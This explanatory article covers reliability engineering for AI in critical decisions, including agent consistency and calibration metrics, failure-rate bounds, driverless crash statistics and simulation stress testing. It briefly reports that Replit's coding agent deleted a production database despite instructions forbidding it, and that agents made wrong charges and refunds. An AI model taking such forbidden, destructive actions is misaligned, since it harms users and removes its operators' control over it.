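# Reliability of AI in critical decisions: test environments, interpretable hybrid models and debugging tools

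## What makes an AI error predictable or detectable

Reliability engineering studies how often technical systems fail, under what conditions and with what consequences. Aviation, nuclear power and car making have relied on it for decades, and engineers now apply it to AI systems that help decide a diagnosis, a benefit claim or when a car brakes. Machine-learning models are statistical and, as *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) notes, they cannot guarantee complete accuracy. In practice, it matters how far people can predict or detect their errors. An error is predictable if someone can say beforehand in which cases it is likely, and detectable if there is a sign of it when it happens, early enough for someone to act.

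### Decisions, failures and faults

A critical decision is one in which an error can cause death, harm to health, loss of liberty or a large financial loss, and is hard to undo. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) describes the case of Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle with a back condition that makes standing painful. His doctor planned a procedure less risky than surgery, but Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, refused to cover one part of it, a steroid injection. The doctors sent more documentation and then asked a third time, but Medicare refused both requests. Magnuson learned only at the third refusal that an AI system had made the decision. Even if Medicare later approved the injection, that could not undo the pain he had while waiting.

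US federal agencies use a related category, "high-impact" AI. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, quotes the official test, under which the AI's output must serve as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's health, civil rights or access to credit. Even if a human signs the decision, Kupor counts the output as its basis when officials in practice approve the output without reviewing the underlying record. Such approval does not make the output more reliable either, because a reviewer who has not read the record cannot check the output against it.

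A failure is an output or action that breaks the stated requirement. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recounts one in which Air Canada's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares. A fault is the defect in code, data, model or rule that causes failures. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a taxonomy of AI incidents, includes the case of a model that returns outdated regulations because the index it searches is stale. The stale index is the fault, and each outdated answer is a failure. A fault can exist long before it causes a failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls a fault dormant until some input activates it, and nobody will notice the stale index until somebody asks about a rule that has changed.

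Some faults stay hidden even while they do harm. A silent error is a fault that yields wrong results without a crash or an alarm. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single component appears to have broken. (The older vocabulary can mislead here. For Avižienis and colleagues a "silent failure" is one in which the system delivers nothing at all, which users tend to notice. Their term for a wrong result that arrives without a warning is "unsignaled failure".)

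An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with software tools, such as searching files, running code or issuing refunds. It can fail by taking a wrong action as well as by giving a wrong answer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the coding assistant of the software company Replit, which deleted a production database (the live data of a working service) despite instructions forbidding it.

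A system's reliability also depends on the conditions in which people use it. The operating envelope is the set of stated conditions under which a reliability claim is meant to hold. For example, a developer might claim that a self-driving car is reliable on dry motorways in daylight, and make no claim about other conditions. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, borrows the idea from automated driving, where engineers call it the operational design domain, and proposes it for AI in general. General-purpose models mostly lack a defined envelope, and Khlaaf argues that this makes their risks intractable to evaluate because they have too many possible uses.

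Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was built on and the cases it is now used on. It can occur when a model trained on one hospital's records is used at a hospital with older patients. Pan and colleagues also list new sensors and new policies among the causes, so a new scanner may be enough even without a change of hospital.

### Why a learned system has no specification to test against

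Symbolic rules reach a decision by matching facts against written conditions. A rule for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, might mark a patient urgent if blood oxygen is below 90 per cent. Anyone who doubts the decision can find the rule responsible. A neural network has no such rule to find. It turns the patient's record into numbers, then processes them through many layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple function. The result is a score for "urgent". During training, an algorithm compares the network's scores with the known answers to past cases and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. A large language model, a neural network trained on text, can write out reasons for its answer, but Pan and colleagues warn that these may be unfaithful to the process that produced it.

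Developers use machine learning mostly for tasks where nobody can write down the rule. There is no complete written rule for what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray, so developers use labelled examples instead. The labels give the right answer for those patients but not for new ones. General-purpose models are even further from having a specification because, as *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out, they have no single task on which to maximise performance. A wrong answer is therefore weaker evidence of a bug than in conventional software, where a mismatch between expected and actual output reveals one. A classifier may mislabel an image without having a bug, since some share of wrong labels is normal for it.

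Testers still need a test oracle, which is a way to decide whether an output is right. Arithmetic is enough for a program that adds up invoices, but for the X-ray model the oracle may be a panel of radiologists, which is slow and expensive, and its members sometimes disagree. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) explains that such difficulties arise because many desired properties are hard to specify formally and often take specialist knowledge to judge.

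Some substitutes take less effort, but *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) calls them partial oracles because they can check only some inputs. One is to run several systems built for the same job and treat disagreement as a sign of error. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) notes that separate implementations can share a mistake and agree on the wrong answer. Metamorphic testing, which the survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) lists among popular oracles, checks a relation between outputs. For example, changing a patient's name should not change the urgency score. A tester can spot a violation without knowing the right score, but a system that gave every patient the same wrong score would pass.

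### Two triage systems with the same accuracy

Suppose two systems each sort 1,000 emergency patients by urgency and each gets 50 wrong, so both are 95 per cent accurate. The first system flags 60 cases as doubtful, including all 50 of its errors, and the second flags none.

With the flags, a reviewer reads 60 files and corrects 50 of them; the other ten were fine. Without the flags, the reviewer must read all 1,000 files to find the same errors. Stopping early doesn't help, because in random order the last of the 50 errors turns up, on average, at about the 981st file, and the reviewer can't know that it was the last. At five minutes a file, the reading takes five hours with the flags and about 83 without them.

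Flagging every error is difficult. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish two ways a detecting mechanism can fail, by raising a false alarm or by missing a real failure, and misses are much worse here. If the 60 flags had covered only 45 of the errors, the other five would be among the 940 unflagged files, and a reviewer would have to go back to reading everything to find them.

| System | Files to read to catch every error | Errors left after reading 60 files |
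|---|---|---|
| 60 flags, covering all 50 errors | 60 | 0 |
| 60 flags, covering 45 errors | 1,000 | 5 |
| No flags | 1,000 | 47 on average |

The imperfect flags are still useful, since reading 60 files removes nine in ten errors. Flags usually come from a confidence score with a cut-off, so their usefulness depends on the score's discrimination (its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones) and calibration (the match between stated confidence and the observed rate of being right). The reviewer cannot tell from the flags alone whether they cover all the errors. Only an earlier test with an oracle, on patients similar to the present ones, can show this.

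Accuracy figures don't show whether errors are predictable or detectable. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, where a person approves each output, and still be unacceptable when it works unattended.

A system without flags can still be useful if its errors follow a pattern. If all 50 errors had fallen among 60 infants, the hospital could send infants straight to a nurse and do as well as with perfect flags. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with an expected performance of 62.5 per cent. For one system, how winding the road is largely predicts where it will succeed, and for another, fog does. Predicting the success of two more requires both facts. For the last two, no simple combination of these facts works, and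 there may be no pattern at all. On a clear day, a passenger could sensibly take the car that struggles in fog, but in either of the last two the passenger would face the same odds on every trip.

Errors also differ in whether they come back when the same system meets the same case again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one question can bring different answers. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into two parts:

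error = bias² + variance

Bias is a model's tendency to settle on one particular wrong answer, and variance is the scatter between its attempts. The measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance, ranging from 0, where every error is consistent, to 1, where none is. The researchers generally drew at least 30 samples per question from models released in 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and safety questionnaires. Variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned or acted. This pattern held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so it can't be explained by harder questions taking longer alone.

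Running a model several times exposes inconsistent errors, because the answers disagree. If the error is consistent, repetition is misleading, since thirty identical wrong answers look like confirmation. But once a tester has found a consistent error, it is predictable and will be in the same place next time.

### The three conditions of a reliability claim

Pan and colleagues hold that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a failure definition, an operating envelope and documented evidence.

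Defining failure takes more thought than it seems to. Khlaaf contrasts two requirements for a self-driving car. One requires the car to get into the right lane for a turn. The other forbids it to cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car can meet the first requirement while violating the second, and a developer who had written down only the first would record a success. Pan and colleagues also count unacceptable conduct as failure, including unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and correct answers that rest on invalid reasoning. They count abstention, which means declining to decide and passing the case to a person or a fallback, as reliable behaviour when the system's reasoning is incomplete or unsupported. But a triage system that handed every patient to a nurse would never fail, so a useful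 claim also includes the number of cases the system must decide itself.

The envelope specifies the intended users, the kinds of input, the tools the system relies on and the changes its developers expect. The evidence comes from tests before release and from monitoring and incident analysis afterwards.

Pan and colleagues specify the failure, the envelope and the evidence for self-driving tests in California. The failure is a disengagement, meaning an exit from autonomous mode, whether or not anything dangerous happened. The envelope is the state's public roads from December 2017 to November 2019, for four companies. The evidence is 479 reported disengagements, together with the miles driven. Waymo had the most disengagements, 224, but the lowest rate, 0.083 per thousand miles. Zoox had only 58, but its rate was 0.593, about seven times Waymo's. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this definition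 of failure misses hazardous manoeuvres in which nobody took over.

On their account, evidence is also valid only while conditions remain materially unchanged, and a new prompt, model, tool or workflow calls for retesting whatever it affects. The California figures therefore don't support any claim about the cars on the road today. Evidence can become outdated even when the operator changes nothing. *Evaluation Blindness* uses the term model drift for cases where a model's outputs shift unnoticed after an upstream provider updates it. This could happen to a hospital that rents its triage model, without the hospital knowing.

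### Where an error can be caught

Testing before release is the earliest chance to find an AI system's errors, and it does so without harming patients. It finds only the errors that the test cases trigger and the test oracle flags as wrong. Rare failures are easy to miss. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases has about a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in a test of 1,000. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend concentrating tests on the conditions where failure is most likely or most severe.

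The form of a model can also make its errors easier to find. If the whole decision rule is short enough to read, a doctor can remove an absurd condition before the system is used on patients. Where a neural network is unavoidable, developers can combine it with explicit rules that block forbidden outputs. This works only to the extent that the rules are right and the network interprets the data correctly. A rule about low blood oxygen, for example, doesn't help a patient whose oxygen level the network gets wrong.

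While a system is in use, a flag, a disagreement between repeated runs or an independent checker can stop a decision and pass it to a person. The check must fit the time available. A benefits office can hold a claim for a day, but a car that must brake within a fraction of a second needs an automatic fallback.

The last place to look is the code and data, where the fault itself lies. Engineers may search there after a failure, or monitor a training run for silent errors before the model is finished. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* lists the program, the software framework beneath it and the data as possible locations. Khlaaf stresses that software failures, unlike those of a worn-out part, are systematic, and that only a change of design or something similar can remove their cause. For example, a reviewer who corrects one outdated answer helps one person, but the stale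 index behind it will keep producing outdated answers until somebody rebuilds it.

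## Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Accuracy doesn't distinguish the two triage systems, so comparing them requires other measurements. Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve, in four groups drawn from older branches of reliability engineering. Consistency is how similarly an agent behaves when it repeats a task. Robustness is how well it handles changes in the wording of a task, the format of the data or the state of its tools. Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results. Safety here means only how often the agent breaks the rules of its job and how much harm follows. Each score ranges from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

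### Consistency and robustness

Suppose a customer service agent gets the same refund request five times, under the same policy, and approves it three times. To measure this kind of inconsistency, a tester runs each task several times and notes p̂, the share of runs that succeed. The task's outcome consistency is

(2p̂ − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. The formula is a rescaled variance. Pass-or-fail results have a variance of p̂(1 − p̂), which is largest, at 0.25, when the runs split evenly. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), which equals (2p̂ − 1)².

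| Runs solved out of five | p̂ | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.04 |

One failure in five runs lowers the score by almost two thirds, but five failures don't lower it at all, because an agent that always fails a task is as consistent as one that always solves it.

Using five runs also makes an erratic agent look more consistent than it is. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but over five runs it will average 0.2 because some tasks split 4–1 or 5–0 by chance. An earlier version of the paper understated consistency. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the research group's online dashboard, the original formula overstated the spread between runs and gave 0 to every task without a unanimous result, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. Four readers noticed the error, and the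 published version uses the formula above.

Inconsistency matters more when an agent has to repeat a task. If an agent has a 90 per cent chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it succeeds five times in a row with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. An agent that always solves the same nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth is also 90 per cent accurate, but it solves those nine all five times, and a tester can find out which task to give to a person.

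The remaining consistency scores compare which kinds of action the agent takes across repeated runs, in what order, and how much time and money it spends. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a data-analysis agent that makes 3 tool calls on one run and 47 on another run of the same request. Both runs may succeed, but nobody could use the first to budget for the second, and an auditor would have to check two procedures.

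Robustness is accuracy after a change divided by accuracy before it, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80 to 60 per cent when users reword their requests scores 0.75 for prompt robustness. The other two robustness scores cover technical faults, such as a search tool that times out, and format changes, such as a database that starts writing dates differently.

### Scoring stated confidence

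The predictability scores compare an agent's confidence in each task, c, with the outcome, y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. For calibration, a tester sorts the tasks into groups by confidence and measures the gap between average confidence and actual success in each group. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

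Here n_b is the number of tasks in group b, N is the total number of tasks, ȳ_b is the group's success rate, and c̄_b is its mean confidence. The calibration score is 1 minus this error.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The tester pairs every success with every failure and counts how often the success had the higher confidence:

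AUROC = pairs in which the success has higher confidence / (successes × failures)

Perfect ranking gives 1, and random confidence gives about 0.5. The Brier score covers both properties at once. It is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome over all T tasks,

Brier score = (1/T) × Σ (c_i − y_i)²

and Rabanser and colleagues again subtract it from 1 so that higher is better.

Two agents that review code illustrate the difference. Agent A always states 70 per cent confidence, while Agent B states 95 per cent when it is right and 30 per cent when it is wrong. If each reviews 100 changes and gets 70 right, and a tie in confidence counts as half a pair, their scores are as follows.

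| | Calibration error | AUROC | 1 − Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| Agent B | 0.125 | 1 | 0.97 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which reviews to check because every review gets the same score. Agent B's percentages are off, but rechecking the reviews it scores below 50 per cent will catch all 30 errors. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than scores that don't separate right answers from wrong ones. A hospital with enough past cases can find that "95 per cent" really means 100 and relabel the scores, but relabelling can't separate cases that all have the same score.

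### Safety and the overall score

Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety from the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule and the average severity of those violations:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity

The safety score weights low-severity violations at 0.25, medium at 0.5 and high at 1. An agent that commits a medium-severity violation in 4 per cent of its tasks scores 0.98, and so does one that commits a high-severity violation in 2 per cent. A hospital is unlikely to treat these agents as equally safe, so the separate figures for frequency and severity matter more than the combined one. The researchers calculate overall reliability as the mean of consistency, robustness and the Brier-based figure, and leave safety out because averaging would hide rare, severe harm.

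### Results for fifteen models

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents worked on two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. The researchers used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. In tau-bench, agents handle customer service for an airline, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. The researchers used only the 26 tau-bench tasks whose grading others had verified.

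Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the models' sampling randomness to zero where they could, so most of the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences in parallel computation. They also had another model reword each task in five ways, changed the data formats, and injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 0.2. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. A language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

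Accuracy rose steadily over the two years. Overall reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. Newer models broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Outcome consistency stayed low. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

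Discrimination generally improved on tau-bench, but most models' confidence was still no better than chance at picking out failures. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, discrimination stagnated or got worse. In the GAIA scores on Princeton's *Benchmark* page, the most accurate agent solved 79.2 per cent of tasks but had the lowest discrimination of all fifteen agents, 0.57, while another agent that solved only 33.2 per cent reached 0.80. People using the more accurate agent would meet far fewer errors, but its confidence would give them almost no warning of those errors.

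Rewording the tasks hurt some models much more than others, especially on GAIA. Most models scored close to the maximum for technical faults and changed formats, but the fault test was mild. In the published pseudocode, 20 per cent of calls fail at first, and the test software retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30, then 50, then 70 per cent chance of recovery. A lasting fault therefore reached the agent in only about 2 per cent of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). A high score on this test is weak evidence that an agent would cope with a tool that stays down for an hour.

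Princeton's tracker covers only these 15 models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, two of the newest, were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. The team had not yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8, and the pattern may not hold for the stronger models developers have released since.

Rabanser and colleagues list several limitations. The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and neither includes diagnoses or benefit claims. The researchers tried only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) per benchmark, and another might give different results. The language model that judged safety makes mistakes. Setting randomness to zero may make agents look more reliable than they are in use, where a higher setting sometimes gives better accuracy. The tau-bench results also call for caution because the benchmark has so few tasks that each makes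 up almost 4 per cent of the total.

### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Separate reliability scores are useful because two models with the same accuracy can fail differently. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that testers can identify, while the other fails on different tasks each time. Building better models would remove the need for these scores if the models became perfectly accurate, since a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully state 100 per cent confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but consider it irrelevant in practice, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

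The tracker's figures partly support the objection. Averaged over both benchmarks, the six most reliable agents are also the six most accurate. Part of this overlap comes from how the Brier score is calculated. If an agent always states its true success rate p, its Brier score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50 per cent accuracy and 0.09 at 90 per cent. Its reliability score therefore improves as it gets more accurate, even if it gets no better at predicting which tasks it will fail.

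Accuracy and reliability are only loosely linked. On GAIA, an agent that solved 25.7 per cent of the tasks got the same overall reliability score, 0.82, as one that solved 76.2 per cent. The least accurate agent, at 12.9 per cent, tied for the highest outcome consistency, 0.84, mostly by failing the same tasks every time. A good reliability score is therefore of little use to a hospital unless accuracy is also high.

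### How many failure-free cases support a claim

A test of 165 tasks can compare agents, but critical decisions often call for failure rates far too low for it to measure. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each case, independently of the others. It gets through n cases without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n cases and no failures can work out how large p would have to be for such a clean run to have only a 5 per cent chance:

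(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n test cases without a failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 3/n. To claim no more than one failure in 10,000 cases, the tester therefore needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. If there is one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n and the same claim requires about 47,000 cases. If an agent solved all 165 of the study's GAIA tasks, the tester could conclude only that its failure rate on such tasks is below 1.8 per cent. For the 26 tau-bench tasks, the bound would be about 11 per cent.

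US aviation rules, which Rabanser and colleagues cite as a model, aim for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing this through flight time alone would take 3 billion hours without such an error, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. AI developers have the same problem, which is one reason they use accelerated testing, focused on the conditions most likely to cause failure.

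The bound holds only if the cases are independent. If a system reads either all or none of each patient's ten scans correctly, 30,000 scans from 3,000 patients count as only 3,000 cases, and the bound is one in 1,000. Rerunning the same 165 tasks doesn't help either, because the repeats provide no evidence about other tasks. The cases must also be a fair sample of the operating envelope, the system must stay the same throughout, and the test oracle must detect the failures. If the oracle misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

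### Why failure counts need exposure and a variance correction

Systems fail in actual use, so measuring reliability means estimating the failure rate and whether it is falling. This requires a measure of exposure, such as miles driven or cases decided. In California's self-driving tests, for example, Waymo had the most disengagements of the four companies but the lowest rate per mile.

Pan and colleagues also used those records to test whether each company's rate fell over time. They modelled the number of disengagements in month t as a Poisson variable, the standard model for counts of independent events, with the mean

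miles × exp(α + βt)

A negative β means the rate per mile is falling. In a Poisson model the variance equals the mean, so a month with 10 expected events should have a variance of 10. Real records often vary more because events cluster. For example, several disengagements may share a cause after a company changes its routes or adds new cars. Pan and colleagues measured this excess variance with a ratio, φ, which is 1 if the Poisson model is right, and multiplied the standard errors by √φ.

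| Company | Monthly change in rate per mile | φ | Clear trend after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | −2.1% | 2.03 | no |
| Cruise | −7.0% | 1.09 | yes |
| Pony AI | −13.6% | 2.99 | yes |
| Zoox | +0.8% | 1.12 | no |

The correction matters most for Waymo. Its β was −0.021 with an uncorrected standard error of 0.011, which put it almost two standard errors from zero, the conventional threshold. The corrected standard error is 0.016, so the apparent improvement could easily be chance. Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest course was to keep monitoring and not to report progress. They add that the correction widens the uncertainty but doesn't explain why the events clustered.

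### Crash rates of driverless cars

Disengagements are an indirect measure of danger. For cars with no driver on board, researchers can count crashes instead. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the newest published study of crash rates and comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. It compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in the same areas and years, and found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68 per cent lower.

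Operators had to report even minor scrapes to the federal regulator, but ordinary drivers don't report those to the police. To make the crash counts comparable, the researchers judged from the written account of each crash whether a reasonable person would have reported it. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 22 per cent of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 met that standard. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo car operating without a driver, over about 50 million miles. Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers, which implies that they would have had about 200 such crashes over the same distance.

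Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. If crashes are independent, a count of 64 is compatible with a true average of roughly 49 to 82. Even if the variance were doubled, as in Waymo's disengagement records, the upper end would stay below 90. The choice of crashes probably favours the human drivers, because the study compared Waymo's reportable crashes with those people reported, and people fail to report about half of all crashes. The result varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

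IIHS found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile for Waymo, but better driving doesn't account for all the avoided injuries, because a car without passengers has fewer people to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that the car was empty in about half of driverless crashes. Driverless crashes were less likely to cause an injury than human drivers' crashes, and Jang attributes about 42 per cent of that difference to empty cars.

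Waymo's own, more recent figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark and 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The second figure implies about 3 such crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark. Waymo has an interest in the result, but outsiders can check the count because the company takes its crash data from public federal reports and publishes a list of the crashes.

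Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta because it had none in either city. Only in Los Angeles has it driven enough miles to show a rate below the human benchmark. The 3/n bound, applied to miles instead of cases, puts the Los Angeles rate below 0.045 per million miles after 67.1 million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 0.15. In Atlanta, after 8.6 million miles, the bound is 0.35, above the human benchmark of 0.22. Average human drivers would have had about a 15 per cent chance of driving that far there without a serious-injury crash.

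Nobody outside the companies can calculate crash rates for other operators. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox, but neither company published its driverless mileage. Jang's method needs no mileage because it compares the mix of crash types. In the more serious rear-end crashes, human drivers struck the other vehicle as often as they were struck, while driverless cars struck the other vehicle only about 0.12 times as often as they were struck. This helps predict what kind of crash a driverless car will have, but not how many.

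Records for AI agents are even more limited. Pan and colleagues suggest using task-hours or tool calls in place of miles, but they found no public repository that records either measure alongside agents' failures in actual use.

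## Simulators that search for rare failures

Collecting tens of thousands of failure-free cases on public roads is slow, and each failure along the way may injure someone. In a simulator, crashes hurt nobody, and engineers can run many tests at once and choose dangerous scenarios instead of waiting for them. But a car fails more often in tests made up of dangerous scenarios than it would in ordinary driving, so engineers need to correct the measured failure rate. A car may also fail in a simulator but do fine on a real road, or the reverse.

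### The parts of a simulated test

A simulated test needs a system under test, a set of scenario parameters, a failure criterion and a way to choose the next scenario. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested the software of a self-driving car that turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses hesitantly. Three numbers define each scenario: how long the pedestrian waits before starting, how far they walk before stopping, and how long they hesitate. The researchers fixed the rest, including the pedestrian's straight path and walking speed of one metre per second.

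The simulator computes what the car's sensors would register and passes this to the driving software, which returns steering and braking commands. The simulator then moves the car and the pedestrian and computes the next sensor readings. Because each command affects later readings, a small steering error early on changes everything the software receives afterwards. At the end, a program checks the record of the run against the failure criterion. In this study, the criterion gives both a verdict and a number that measures how much the run would have to change to become unsafe. A search can use this number to look more closely around runs that nearly failed.

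Engineers describe scenarios at four levels, which *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) lists as functional, abstract, logical and concrete. A functional scenario is a sentence such as "A pedestrian crosses in front of a turning car", and an abstract scenario is a formal version of that sentence. A logical scenario adds a range for each parameter, and a concrete scenario has one value from each range. Only a concrete scenario can run, so the search consists of picking values from these ranges.

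### Random sampling and importance sampling

Random sampling draws scenarios as often as they occur in ordinary traffic, so the share of failed runs directly estimates the failure rate, but it finds rare failures very slowly. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in 1 run in 10,000 and the controller fails in a tenth of those cases. The failure rate is then 1 in 100,000, so 10,000 random runs will probably contain no failures.

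Importance sampling makes the dangerous event common and then corrects for having done so. If P(x) is the probability of scenario x in ordinary traffic and q(x) is its probability in the test, then the estimate from n runs is

failure rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio P/q is the weight of the run.

Suppose the tester makes the pedestrian step out in half of 10,000 runs. The controller fails in about 500 of those 5,000 runs. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is 500 × 0.0002 / 10,000, which is the true rate of 1 in 100,000. The number of failures would typically vary by about 22 between tests, an error of about 4 per cent. Random sampling would need about 53 million runs to be as precise.

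The estimate is right on average as long as the test gives some chance to every scenario that can occur and cause a failure. Even then, a single estimate can be far too low. Suppose the controller also fails in 1 in 50,000 runs without a pedestrian, perhaps because low sun blinds a camera. The true rate is now about 3 in 100,000, but there is a 90% chance that the 5,000 runs without a pedestrian will contain no such failure, and the estimate will stay at about 1 in 100,000. The estimate also depends on P. If pedestrians step out twice as often as the tester assumes, they cause failures twice as often as estimated.

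### Searching for the most likely failure

Importance sampling works best when the tester already knows which events are dangerous. In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm finds them. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, let the algorithm choose a disturbance x at each time step, such as a gust of wind or a movement by another vehicle. Its aim is to

maximise Π p(x_t | s_t), provided that the run ends in failure

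where p(x_t | s_t) is the probability of the disturbance at step t, given the state of the simulation. The probability matters because a failure is almost always possible. An oncoming car could swerve into the lane at the last moment, and no driving software could avoid it.

The algorithm learns by trial and error from a reward with three parts. At each step it receives log p, the logarithm of the probability of that step's events. A run that ends in failure receives a fixed bonus, and any other run receives a penalty equal to the miss distance, a measure of how far it was from failing. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so more probable sequences of events score higher. If a pedestrian steps out (1 in 10,000) and then hesitates (1 in 10), the logarithms add up to −11.5, while a last-moment swerve with a probability of 1 in 10 million scores −16.1. Both crashes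 receive the same bonus, so the algorithm learns to favour the pedestrian crash. The miss distance guides the algorithm before it has found any failure, because missing a pedestrian by half a metre brings a smaller penalty than missing by five.

*Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (Cho and Behl, 2020) describes a similar learning tester for self-driving cars. The tester found that dense fog disabled the car's perception and left it stopped in the road. How much this matters depends on how often such fog occurs where the car will drive.

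Lee and colleagues applied their method to prototypes of ACAS X, which the US aviation regulator was developing to warn pilots of impending collisions. Their algorithm searched for near mid-air collisions between two or three simulated aircraft. They had only the compiled program and could not see its internal state, so the algorithm controlled the simulator's random seeds, the numbers that determine its random draws. Reusing the same seeds reproduced the encounter. A second version ran ACAS X alongside its predecessor, TCAS, and looked for encounters in which only the new system failed. Developers can use the same comparison to look for new faults after a software update.

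| Method | How it chooses scenarios | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | As often as in ordinary traffic | Failure rate | Very slow for rare failures |
| Importance sampling | Dangerous ones more often, then reweighted | Failure rate | Can miss dangers the tester didn't expect |
| Adaptive stress testing | Learns which disturbances cause failure | Likely examples of failure | Gives no failure rate |

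Adaptive stress testing also cannot prove that a system has no failures. Once the algorithm finds a failure, it searches only for more probable versions of it, so finding other kinds may require separate searches.

### Traffic trained to cause crashes

Importance sampling gets harder in traffic because the weight of a run is a product of ratios, one for the other vehicles' manoeuvres at each time step. If the test alters many manoeuvres, the weights spread over many orders of magnitude and a few runs dominate the estimate. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues kept the traffic natural nearly all the time. A neural network learned when a nearby vehicle should do something dangerous, such as cutting in, and with what probability.

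Ordinary reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) failed at a simpler version of this task, in which the network only had to cause crashes, because most driving is uneventful and teaches the network nothing about crashes. The network was able to learn after the researchers removed the uneventful moments, which made up 99.3 per cent of all time steps, from the training data.

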